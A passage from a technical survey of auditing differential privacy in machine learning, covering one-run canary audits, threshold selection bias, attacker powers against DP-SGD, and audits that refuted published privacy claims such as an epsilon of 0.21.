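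An auditor who sees every update can also collect one observation per step, so two training runs, one with the canary and one without, give thousands of observations. The auditor uses them to estimate the privacy loss of a single step and combines the steps as a privacy accountant would. Nasr and colleagues used this method to find implementation errors that earlier audits had missed.

### Auditing in one training run

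An audit can also use fewer training runs by planting many canaries in each one. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* includes several random canaries per run and treats each as a separate test. Tests within one run can be correlated, so it uses confidence intervals that are narrower when the measured correlation is small.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the number of training runs needed for an audit to one. Their auditor flips a fair coin for each of m canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, then trains a single model. The auditor scores the canaries, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest, which leaves fewer guesses but makes a larger share of them correct.

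If the procedure is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the same as under randomised response. Steinke and colleagues prove that this holds even when the auditor already knows whether the other guesses were right. The probability of getting at least v of r guesses right is therefore at most the probability of getting at least v heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. Because independent coin flips decide which canaries are included, the auditor doesn't have to treat the canaries as one group, which would mean dividing the bound by m. When δ is above zero, the probability of error grows by at most 2mδ, and usually by much less.

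If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, for example, the raw estimate of epsilon is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and the 95% confidence lower bound is 1.6. The number of guesses now limits the bound, as the number of runs did before. Even if all 100 guesses were correct, the lower bound would be only 3.5.

Steinke and colleagues planted 5,000 canaries while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The auditor could see every update and insert gradients of its own choice. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy at ε = 8 from 78% to 76%. The audit found these lower bounds:

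| Proved ε | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

### Why one run falls short

A standard audit can bring the lower bound as close to the true ε as the auditor wants, given enough runs and the best attack on the worst-case datasets. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) prove in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that one-run audits cannot always do this, even with the best possible guesser. They identify three causes of this gap and illustrate each with a procedure that provides no privacy.

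A procedure that publishes one random record exposes a single canary, so the auditor has to guess blindly about the others. A procedure that publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p, and otherwise nothing, will probably publish nothing in the one run the auditor sees. The third cause is interference between canaries. Suppose each record is a single bit and the procedure publishes only whether the number of ones is odd. An attacker who knows all the other bits can deduce the last one, but an auditor who has randomised all the bits can do no better than chance.

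Canaries can interfere with each other in DP-SGD because it releases only a sum of gradients. If canaries A and B change the same parameter by the same amount, a change of that size shows that one of them was in the batch but not which one. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows whether B was there, but the guesser in a one-run audit doesn't know this because coin flips decide which canaries are included.

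An auditor who can insert gradients avoids the problem by using "Dirac" canaries, each of which changes a single, different parameter. This limits the number of canaries to at most the number of parameters. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) derives the related condition that auditing n canaries in one run requires at least n independent sources of noise, and n must be large enough for the statistics to stabilize.

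Adding canaries can raise the measured bound even though they interfere with one another. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters, 100 steps and a proved ε of 2, and had the auditor make 100 guesses. The average lower bound was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight, because the larger pool contained more canaries that the auditor could guess confidently. Beyond a certain number, interference outweighed this benefit. They also tested an auditor who learns the true answer for each canary after guessing it, and can subtract that canary's effect before the next guess. In a simulation of a single step, this auditor's bound kept rising as they added canaries, while the ordinary auditor's bound fell beyond five canaries per parameter.

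Steinke and colleagues used Dirac canaries for their strongest attack, so interference between canaries cannot explain why they certified a lower bound of only 1.8 when the proved ε was 4. Under randomised response with ε = 4, every guess would be right with probability 98%. Gaussian noise with the same ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives evidence that strong for only a few in every 100,000 included canaries. The audit had only 5,000 canaries in total, so most of its guesses rested on much weaker evidence.

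### Modelling the scores

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) brings the Gaussian assumption into one-run audits. The auditor adds up each canary's contribution to the updates over all steps and keeps the total as a number instead of reducing it to a guess. The totals of the excluded canaries form one bell curve, and those of the included canaries form another, slightly wider and shifted upwards. The auditor estimates the mean and standard deviation of each curve, builds a 95% confidence region for these four numbers, and reports the smallest ε given by any combination in the region.

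At a proved ε of 8 on CIFAR-10, this audit certified a lower bound of 6.7. In the same comparison, the method of Steinke and colleagues certified 3.3. A 2025 method by Saeed Mahloujifar, Luca Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri, which keeps yes-or-no guesses but tests them against a whole trade-off curve, certified 4.7. With 100 canaries, the Gaussian method gave tighter bounds than the others did with nearly 2,500.

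Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in a DP-SGD implementation with a claimed ε of 8. An audit detects an error only if its lower bound on ε exceeds 8.

| Planted error | True ε | Guesses, (ε, δ) pair | Guesses, trade-off curve | Two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the clipping norm | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as accounted for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
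| Twice the accounted sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The Gaussian audit detected all three errors, the trade-off curve audit two, and the original one-run audit none.

The Gaussian bound relies on more assumptions than the others. The canary's clipped gradient must have the full length C at every step, which a Dirac canary ensures, and the ordinary training records must not contribute in the canary's direction. Agrawal and colleagues checked the second assumption by comparing the scores with simulations that contained no ordinary records, and found differences only in the extreme tails. They also estimate that, for their settings, the scores' distribution differs from a Gaussian by about 2 × 10⁻⁸, far less than their δ of 10⁻⁵. All three planted errors change the size or position of the curves but leave them bell-shaped. An error that occasionally exposed a record in some other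 way might change that shape, and the audit could then miss the error or misjudge its size.

### Better canaries and better scores

Auditors who can plant only real records, and see only the final model, get much weaker lower bounds on epsilon. Two 2026 papers try to improve this kind of audit. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) look for canaries that are easy to detect but don't interfere with one another. They show that, in linear regression, adding one canary doesn't change the loss on another if their input vectors are orthogonal after adjusting for the rest of the data. Their method, IBIS, starts from training images that strongly affect their own loss but barely affect each other's. It then modifies the images to make them easier to detect, while penalizing similar representations in the network.

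The first test of IBIS used a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without differential privacy. At an FPR of 5%, the attack found 31% of the IBIS canaries, 22% of randomly chosen images with wrong labels, and 5% of ordinary images, which is no better than chance. With canaries from the best earlier design method, the attack found 15%, and those canaries took 96 to 120 hours to produce, compared with 1.2 hours for IBIS. When IBIS ran without its penalty for similar canaries, the attack found only 11%.

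These gains mostly disappear under DP-SGD. At a proved ε of 10, the IBIS canaries gave an average lower bound of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the earlier method's canaries, a difference well within the variation between runs. Mislabelled images gave 0.45. At ε = 1, every method's bound was close to zero. Standard auditing remains stronger on the model trained without privacy, where an optimised canary tested over 1,288 runs reached a TPR of 72%. Those runs took about 170 hours on a GPU, compared with 1.3 hours for the whole one-run audit.

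Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, improve the score instead. Each of LiRA's shadow models needs its own training run, which would defeat the purpose of a one-run audit. So Rita and colleagues estimate what the canary's loss would be if it had not been in the training data, by querying the audited model on similar images, either from the test set or made by an image generator. Images too close to the canary don't work well, because a model that has memorised the canary also does unusually well on them. The best version therefore evaluates the similar images on an early checkpoint, saved before the model had memorised much.

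| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 1.29 | 1.24 | 0.79 |
| Similar images, early checkpoint | 1.78 | 1.88 | 1.38 |
| LiRA with shadow models | 2.99 | 3.16 | 2.37 |

The figures are empirical values of ε for classifiers trained with DP-SGD, and are useful for comparing scores but are not certified bounds. For each model, Rita and colleagues tried 625 combinations of "in" and "out" guesses and kept the highest ε, then averaged these values over 64 models.

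### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

Keeping the best of many results breaks the 95% guarantee. In the example with 1,000 runs on each side, suppose a slightly higher threshold gives 190 hits and 6 false alarms. The bound rises from 2.26 to 2.55, enough to refute a claim of ε = 2.5. But the drop from 10 false alarms to 6 may be luck, and an auditor who searches for the best threshold will tend to pick one whose result was helped by chance.

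Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect by simulating audits of Gaussian noise with a known μ. When the auditor chose the best threshold on the same scores, up to 19.4% of the bounds exceeded the true value, when at most 5% should have. More data raised this share. For μ = 2, it was 1.8% with 100 runs on each side, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

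They compare several ways to correct the problem. The simplest is to fix the threshold in advance, but a poor choice can give a very loose bound. The auditor can also choose the threshold on some of the runs and calculate the bound on the rest. A Bonferroni correction allows the auditor to choose from a fixed list of thresholds by dividing the permitted error among them. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every threshold at once, but adds the same margin to each error rate however small the rate is. Applied to the same example, with the same TPR and FPR, they give:

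| Method | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 2.26 |
| Threshold chosen on half of the runs | 1.97 |
| Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds | 1.93 |
| DKW inequality | 1.09 |

Only the threshold fixed in advance gives a bound that refutes a claim of ε = 2. The DKW bound is low because its margin, 4.3 percentage points, is large compared with an FPR of 1%. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a fifth method as a default. It splits the runs into five parts, chooses a threshold on each part and calculates a bound from the other four, dividing the permitted error by five. It then reports the largest of the five bounds.

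They then repeated six published audits, five of which had chosen the threshold or the number of guesses on the same scores used to compute the bound. For those five, the best valid bound was 5% to 93% lower than the bound from the original method. Nasr and colleagues' bound fell from 6.83 to 5.38 at a proved ε of 8, and from 0.54 to 0.04 at a proved ε of 1. The bound from Steinke and colleagues' one-run audit fell by 13% and 34% at the same two settings. Steinke and colleagues had acknowledged reporting the best number of guesses, but considered the issue minor. Jagielski and colleagues had chosen their threshold on separate runs, and the five-part method raised their bounds by 16% to 40%.

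These reductions probably overstate the original error, because the valid methods are stricter than necessary. In the simulations, their bounds exceeded the true value in less than 0.5% of audits, although the confidence level allows 5%. Dorseuil and colleagues still regard the older figures as informative estimates, but not as certified bounds.

The same problem arises when an auditor tries several attacks or canaries and reports the best result. If 20 independent audits each have a 5% chance of producing a lower bound above the true ε, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for producing private synthetic data, fixes its thresholds on separate calibration data and divides the permitted 5% error equally among five canaries. It applies this correction separately to each variant of the attack, so reporting only the best variant would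 require a further correction.

The raw estimate overstates the lower bound by more when there are fewer runs. Both 20 hits with 1 false alarm in 100 runs and 20,000 hits with 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 runs give an estimate of 3.0, but the bounds are 0.84 and 2.92. With no false alarms, the estimate is infinite even if the attack had only three hits in 1,000 runs. In that case, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the TPR is 0.06% and the upper limit on the FPR is 0.37%, so the audit gives no positive lower bound on epsilon.

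## How close do real attacks come to the limit?

When an attacker has every power that the privacy proof allows, the lower bound on ε measured by an audit can come close to the upper bound proved by a privacy accountant. The measured ε usually falls well short of the proved ε if the attacker sees only the finished model, although newer attacks have narrowed the gap.

### What the attacker can see and control

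The proof covers very strong attackers, partly because differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including contrived ones. Accountants also add up the losses from all the steps, as if the attacker saw every step and could choose the target's gradient. Most trainers publish only the final model, but nobody knows how to use this in a proof that covers neural networks in general.

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and colleagues tested how much each of these powers matters by running six attacks on DP-SGD, each with more power than the one before. They used three datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Purchase (online customers' shopping records). Each measurement used 1,000 runs, so the measured ε could not exceed 5.6.

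| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Final model's loss on the target | Nothing | 4 (CIFAR-10) | 0.31 |
| Crafted input | Final model's loss on the target | The target record | Several values | About a tenth of the proved ε |
| Every update | All intermediate models | The target record | 2 (Purchase) | 0.25 |
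| Changing input | All intermediate models | A new record at each step | 2 (Purchase) | 0.37 |
| Inserted gradient | All intermediate models | The target's gradient | 1 | 0.3 |
| Crafted dataset | All intermediate models | The target's gradient and all other records | 4 | 3.6 |

In the outputs-only attack, the target was an ordinary record, and the attacker answered "member" if the model's loss on it was low. On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 4, the attack had a TPR of 0.017 and an FPR of 0.002. On MNIST it did little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues suggest that handwritten digits look so alike that one more image hardly changes the model.

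The measured ε of 0.31 is low partly because there were few runs. The attack had 17 hits and 2 false alarms in 1,000 runs on each side, a ratio of 8.5, which gives a raw ε estimate of 2.1. If the same rates held over 100,000 runs on each side, the lower bound would be about 1.95. Even the best possible attack might not find many more members at this FPR. If the run's trade-off curve is nearly Gaussian, an ε of 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ allows a TPR of only about 2.5% at an FPR of 0.2%. But with only two false alarms, the true FPR could be as high as 0.7%, where the ceiling is about 6%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the attack was close to the best possible one.

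To craft the input, the attacker trains shadow models on similar data and alters an image until those models classify it badly. Training on such an image changes a model noticeably, and the measured ε rose on all three datasets. Also seeing every intermediate model helped only slightly, while inserting a different record at each step, chosen to lower the model's loss on a fixed test image, helped more.

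The proof also covers an attacker who inserts a gradient directly instead of a record. Nasr and colleagues inserted one into the parameters that ordinary training changes least, then checked whether those parameters had shifted. At a proved ε of 1, the measured ε was 0.3. They describe this as almost tight, although it is less than a third of the proved value and the gap widened at larger ε.

Part of the remaining gap came from the other records, whose gradients vary from batch to batch and so help to hide the inserted record's gradient. The last attack removed this variation by using a dataset that the initial model already labelled perfectly, so the other gradients were close to zero. It also set the learning rate to zero so that noise from earlier steps could not change the model and make those gradients larger. The model learns nothing this way, but the guarantee has to hold for any settings.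 The measured ε of 3.6 shows that a better accountant cannot reduce the proved ε much without assuming a weaker attacker.

### Inserted gradients on ordinary data

Attacks can come close to the limit without a contrived dataset. In their 2023 audit, Nasr and colleagues inserted gradients into training on natural datasets, observed every update, and measured values of ε close to the proved ones. At a proved ε of 8, the measured ε was 5.38 even after Dorseuil and colleagues' correction for the choice of threshold.

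Fred Lu and colleagues had earlier concluded that leakage depends on the dataset. Nasr and colleagues attribute this finding to weak attacks, because their own attacks came close to the proved ε on a range of datasets.

Some real attackers have these powers. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model by sending updates computed on their own data. A malicious participant can submit any gradient it likes and receives the updated model after each round. An outside attacker usually sees only the final model. When Nasr and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 models from the outside, they measured an ε of about 1.6, compared with a proved ε of 8.

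### When only the final model is public

Keeping the intermediate models secret seems as if it should help, but a simple calculation shows that it need not. Suppose that an attacker can insert a gradient of length C into one parameter that the other records never change, and that the target is in every batch. After T steps, the inserted gradients have moved that parameter by T · C, in units that ignore the learning rate and batch size. The noise has a standard deviation of σC√T. The ratio is

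μ = √T/σ

which is exactly the shift available to an attacker who sees every step. With T = 100 and σ = 5, μ is 2, and both attackers can find 37% of members at an FPR of 1%.

With random batches, the target joins about qT of the T batches, so the total change in the parameter gives a shift of about q√T/σ. An attacker who sees every step can do better by giving more weight to the steps in which the target probably took part. By the Gaussian approximation, this advantage is negligible at σ = 4 but large at σ = 0.5. Hiding the intermediate models therefore helps against this attack only when the noise is low.

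Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot published an audit of this kind in 2025. *Beyond Membership* adapts it for replace-one neighbours by choosing the parameter that changes least during training and using its total change as the score. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, count the original audit as nearly tight, meaning that its measured ε is within about 30% of the proved one. But Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, noted that a significant gap remained when the batches were random. They also pointed out that for some specially designed loss functions, hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection even with random batches, so any proof that hiding them helps must assume something about the loss.

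In Annamalai and De Cristofaro's own audit, the attacker chose the model's initial parameters and one training image, which was blank, but inserted no gradients. The attacker then saw only the final model's loss on that image. The privacy guarantee holds for any initial parameters, because the proof compares two runs that start from the same point. The initial parameters came from ordinary training on similar data, so the model already performed well on most records and their gradients were small, which made the blank image's gradient stand out.

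The table shows the measured ε, averaged over five audits of 200 models each:

| Proved ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, chosen start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, chosen start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

On CIFAR-10 at a proved ε of 10, changing only the initial parameters raised the measured ε sevenfold. Tests on MNIST suggest that smaller gradients at the start of private training contribute to this effect. Over five epochs of pretraining, the average length of the clipped gradients at that point fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and the measured ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

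At a proved ε of 1 or 2, the results are close to zero even with the chosen start, partly because 200 models are too few to detect so small an effect. Every batch contained the whole dataset, which makes auditing easier but removes the protection that random batches give. The thresholds were also chosen on the same scores that were reported.

The chosen start is somewhat realistic, because anyone who fine-tunes a public model on private data starts from parameters that someone else trained, often on similar data. In a test that fine-tuned only the last layer of a model pretrained on ImageNet, the measured ε was above 8 at a proved ε of 10, and it was only slightly lower when that layer started from ordinary initial values.

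### A red-team exercise on genomic data

Most audits use image classifiers and canaries that the auditor designed. In a 2025 exercise, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave outside teams a more realistic task. Four participants in a federated system had trained models to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. The teams had to work out which participant, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. They could query each model but not see its parameters.

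*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that scored best overall, which combined the scores of seven different trained attack models with the model's loss. One dishonest participant helped by revealing its own data. For that participant's model, with 13 members and 103 non-members, Bertoli also calculated the TPR at an FPR of at most 1%.

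| Protection | Share of the 73 records assigned correctly | TPR at FPR of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 46% |
| ε = 200 | 38% | 31% |
| ε = 10 | 25% | 0% |

Guessing would be right about 26% of the time, so the attack failed at ε = 10. The measured protection at ε = 200 is more surprising, because an ε of 200 guarantees practically nothing. But the fall from 53% to 38% is only 11 records, and the private models also used a different optimiser and different normalisation layers, so the noise may not have caused the whole difference.

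The TPRs are even less certain, since each member found changes them by 7.7 percentage points. An attack that finds none of 13 members could still have a true TPR as high as 25%. For comparison, a Gaussian trade-off curve with ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ allows a TPR of about 37% at this FPR.

The models with ε = 10 may also have leaked little because they learned little. Bertoli simulated the whole federated system over 50 rounds with different amounts of local training. Models without noise reached an accuracy of about 93%, those with ε = 200 reached 80% to 85%, and those with ε = 10 reached only 16% to 47%, while guessing gives about 25%. An attack's failure against a model that has not learned the task is weak evidence that the same ε would protect a useful one.

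### Equal ε, unequal leakage

Even useful models with the same proved ε can leak very different amounts. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD using many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. They adjusted the noise so that every combination had the same ε and δ. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pretrained one, so that poor training could not explain low leakage.

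One dataset contains profiles of invented authors. After training, the researchers asked the model which genre each author wrote in and counted how often the answer contained the right one. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama-2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others gave it for almost none. The spread between versions grew with ε, model size and dataset size.

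This test measures memorisation rather than membership inference, and it does not show that any model violated its guarantee. Each author appeared in several paraphrased records, while ε covered only single records. But all the models in a comparison had the same dataset and proved ε, so neither explains why some revealed so much more than others.

Raising the learning rate increased memorisation most, although the learning rate is not used to calculate ε. More steps and larger batches also increased memorisation. For a fixed total amount of training, large batches with few steps leaked less than small batches with many steps. Trainers usually choose settings for accuracy at a given ε, and Hu and colleagues found that settings that improved accuracy also tended to increase memorisation.

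Two runs with the same published ε and δ can allow different TPRs at the same FPR, because the trade-off curve also depends on the choice of settings. Hu and colleagues simulated runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps that all had ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶ but had different values of ε at any other δ.

A privacy audit did little to explain why models with the same proved ε differed in memorisation. The measured ε varied between these models, but its rank correlation with memorisation was only −0.13. The audit may have been too weak to show each model's true ε, or the true ε may have little to do with this kind of memorisation. Either way, a regulator who tests one model at ε = 8 and finds no leakage cannot conclude that other models with the same or a smaller ε are equally safe.

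### Weak attacks or a pessimistic proof?

When the measured ε is far below the proved one, either the attack was weak or the proof is pessimistic about attackers of that kind. Past audits give good reason to suspect the attack. On CIFAR-10, the measured ε at a proved value of 10 rose from 0.69 to 4.96 with the same clipping, noise and accountant. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021. At a proved ε of 4, an attack using only the model's outputs measured 0.31, while the strongest attack measured 3.6.

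Canaries are also still improving. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) repeatedly trains a model on a random half of the canaries, calculates how a small change to each canary would have affected the audit, and adjusts the canaries accordingly. The calculation runs back through the entire training process, which earlier canary design methods did not attempt. The IBIS canaries discussed in the previous section, however, brought little improvement under DP-SGD.

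Evidence also suggests that the proof overestimates what a real attacker can learn. It assumes that the attacker can subtract every other record's gradient exactly, while a real attacker has to deal with both their variation and the added noise. In Annamalai and De Cristofaro's experiments on CIFAR-10 at a proved ε of 10, the measured ε was 7.01 with 100 training images and 4.96 with 25,000. This fits the idea that other records hide the target, although the larger dataset may just need a better attack. For attackers who can insert records but not gradients, Nasr and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a stronger attack could narrow the gap between measured and proved ε but was unlikely to close it.

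Jason Altschuler and Kunal Talwar proved in 2022 that if the loss is convex and the intermediate models are kept secret, the privacy loss of the final model stops growing after a certain number of training steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this result doesn't cover them.

Both explanations can be right, for different attackers. If the attacker sees every update and can insert gradients, the proved ε is nearly exact, so low measurements reflect weak attacks or too few runs. If the attacker can only query the finished model, the true limit lies between the ε measured with the best attack so far and the proved ε. More experiments can raise the lower end of that range, but lowering the upper end requires a proof.

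### Lowering the measured ε alone

Some researchers and companies have accepted very large values of ε because known attacks failed. An early paper by Nicholas Carlini and others suggested that language models trained with ε = 10⁵ might be safe in practice. Nasr and colleagues reject this reasoning in general, because an attacker with full access succeeds about as often as the proved ε allows. Differential privacy holds for every attack, dataset and canary, but a low measured ε applies only to the ones tested.

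HAMP, a defence without a formal guarantee, trains a classifier to be less confident, then replaces the confidence scores in its answers with scores obtained from random images. This defeats attacks that look for unusually confident answers. In 2024, Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr got around HAMP by ignoring the scores. They shifted and flipped each image in 18 ways and recorded how often the model still gave the right label. Modi and colleagues repeated the attack on mislabelled canaries and identified 28.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

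Modi and colleagues designed a defence that also keeps the formal guarantee. After each epoch, the trainer gives every record a score, such as the largest entry in its gradient, and drops the highest-scoring records in each class from training. In their main tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they dropped five records per class each time, up to about a tenth of the data in total. Canaries tend to have unusual gradients, so the filter usually removes them early.

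The filter uses the private data but does not weaken the guarantee, because each score depends only on the record itself and on parameters that already contain noise. Suppose the records in one class score 9, 7, 5 and 3, a canary would score 8, and the filter drops the two highest-scoring records. Without the canary, the records scoring 5 and 3 remain; with it, those scoring 7, 5 and 3 remain. The two filtered datasets still differ by one record, so they are neighbouring datasets at every later step and the accountant's calculation is unchanged.

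The same example shows why the proved ε does not improve either. The canary is removed before training, but its presence in the original data determines whether the record scoring 7 stays in training, so an attacker could in principle look for traces of that record instead.

The measured ε fell sharply. These are the results for attacks with crafted inputs, all at a proved ε of 10:

| Dataset | Canary | Measured ε without the filter | Measured ε with the filter |
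|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| MNIST | Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| MNIST | Image along the direction in which the data varies least | 3.46 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Image along the direction in which the data varies least | 2.93 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Image altered to make the model misclassify it | 1.14 | 0.07 |

Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.6% to 97.9%, but on Purchase it fell from 87.7% to 83.1% at a proved ε of 10. The filter also removes unusual records that are not canaries. In a version of MNIST where 0.5% of each class had an unusual colour, it dropped all of those images and only about 1% of the others.

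The estimates without the filter tend to be high because Modi and colleagues, as is common, chose the threshold on the same models they used to estimate ε and assumed a Gaussian trade-off curve. For the blank MNIST canary, choosing the threshold on half of the models and dropping the Gaussian assumption reduces the measured ε from 3.71 to 0.18. An audit with only 400 models can therefore produce an ε near zero even without any defence.

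Modi and colleagues also looked for attacks that would defeat the filter. They first tried to design an image that the filter would not remove, but in every attempt the filter found it well before training ended. Attackers who could insert gradients did better. With 500 identical gradients, each just small enough to stay below the filter's threshold, the measured ε for the whole group was 27.26 with or without the filter. This is consistent with a proved ε of 10 for a single record, since a group of 500 may leak far more than one record.

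Another attack exploited the filter. It inserted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 gradients of size 5/6 pointing the opposite way, so the two groups cancelled out. Without the filter, the measured ε for all the inserted gradients together was 4.43. With it, the measured ε rose to 27.26, because the filter removed the larger gradients and nothing cancelled the smaller ones. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this attack with real inputs, because they could not control the size of each input's gradient throughout training, and the filter consistently removed only about 1% of the canaries it was meant to remove.

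## What follows when an attack exceeds the limit?

The proved ε covered a single record, so the attacks that inserted hundreds of gradients did not violate the guarantee. If an attack exceeds the limit for one record by more than chance can explain, some part of the privacy claim is wrong. The ratio limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no attack can exceed it on a procedure that has the claimed ε.

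### What an excess refutes

A published ε limits an attack only if four conditions hold:

- The proof is correct for the algorithm as described on paper.
- The code carries out that algorithm, including the way it draws batches and noise.
- The privacy accountant is correct and used the settings of the actual run.
- The attacker is trying to distinguish two datasets that differ in one protected unit, and sees only what the analysis lets an attacker see.

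An attack that exceeds the limit shows that at least one condition is false, but not which one. If one of the first three fails, the claimed ε is no longer proven. If only the last one fails, the guarantee may still hold, and the attack tested something the guarantee never covered.

The trainer cannot object that the attacker or the canary was unrealistic, because the guarantee covers those cases too.

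### Excesses that leave the guarantee intact

Chance is the simplest explanation, especially if the auditor chose the threshold using the same scores that measured the attack's success. A second audit with new models is a good check, because two independent valid audits at 95% confidence have at most a 1 in 400 chance of both overstating ε.

A flawed test set can also produce a high ratio even if the model leaks nothing. Researchers who attack large language models often don't know the training data, so they use text from sources the model probably trained on as members and later text as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight such test sets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. On each, a simple rule that never queried a model beat the best published attack.

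In one set, the members were scientific papers from before March 2023 and the non-members were papers from that month. Guessing "member" for papers that cited only work from before 2022 found 10.6% of members with no false positives. On a set of Wikipedia excerpts, a classifier that used only the words in the text found 94.7% of members at an FPR of 5%, while the best attack on a model had found 43.2%. The classifier would do just as well if the model had never seen the excerpts, so its TPR-to-FPR ratio of 19 does not refute an ε below 2.9. The experiments with clustered census records by Humphries and colleagues had the same weakness. An audit avoids it by training on the same data with and without one canary.

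The attack may also use a different kind of neighbour from the one in the guarantee. In *Beyond Membership*, the attacker already knows that a person's record is in the data and wants to learn, for example, its label. The two neighbouring datasets therefore contain different versions of the record, which is a replace-one change. For a single step with σ = 1, this can double the shift from 1 to 2 and raise ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ from 4.38 to 10.0. A measured ε of 9 in this test would not violate an add-or-remove guarantee of 4.38.

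The experiments in *Beyond Membership* fit this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained image model on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, their swap attacks exceeded the add-or-remove ε but stayed within the replace-one ε. With large sampling probabilities, replacing one input record was enough to exceed the add-or-remove ε. On a network trained from scratch on shopping records, only attacks that inserted gradients exceeded it. The guarantee held in every case, but someone who wanted to keep a label secret had less protection than the reported ε suggested.

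Finally, the attacker may have seen more than the analysis assumes, such as a training log that lists which batches contained the target. The guarantee still holds for the model alone, but the privacy accounting did not include the log.

### A claimed epsilon of 0.21

One well-documented violation concerns a variant of DP-SGD from *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022). In a fully connected layer, one sample's gradient is the product of the layer's input and an error signal from the next layer. If the input has length at most C₁ and the signal has length at most C₂, the gradient has length at most C₁ · C₂. The method clips the input and the signal to these lengths, so the trainer does not have to compute a separate gradient for every sample, and then adds Gaussian noise to each layer's gradient.

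Stevens and colleagues reported 98.7% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.07, while the best earlier result they cited for DP-SGD was 98.1% at ε = 2.93. They credited the small clipping norms, which allow less noise, but a smaller clipping norm also shrinks the gradients, so it can't explain the improvement by itself.

At its most accurate settings, the released code reached 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The accounting used ρ, the measure from the US census example. It added 10⁻⁵ for each trained layer in each epoch, so four layers over 25 epochs gave ρ = 0.001. The conversion ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)) then gives about 0.216, close to the claimed value.

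Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited this code in five steps:

1. They gave wrong labels to 25 MNIST test images and trained 1,000 models with each image and 1,000 with none. They kept the image with the largest lower bound on ε.
2. They added a checkerboard pattern to a corner of this image to make it easier to detect.
3. They trained 2,000 more models, half of them with the image, and chose a loss threshold of 2.64.
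4. They discarded all of these models, so that the choices could not bias the result.
5. They trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 MNIST training images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the canary. The attack answered "member" when the loss on the canary was below 2.64.

The attack had 4,922 hits and 174 false alarms, a TPR of 4.9% and an FPR of 0.17%. With ε = 0.21, the ratio limit at this FPR would allow about 216 hits. Tramèr and colleagues then calculated confidence limits so strict that the probability of an error was below 10⁻¹⁰. The TPR was at least 4.491% and the FPR at most 0.274%, so

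ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) ≈ 2.79

This is 13 times the claimed value. According to the paper, training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence.

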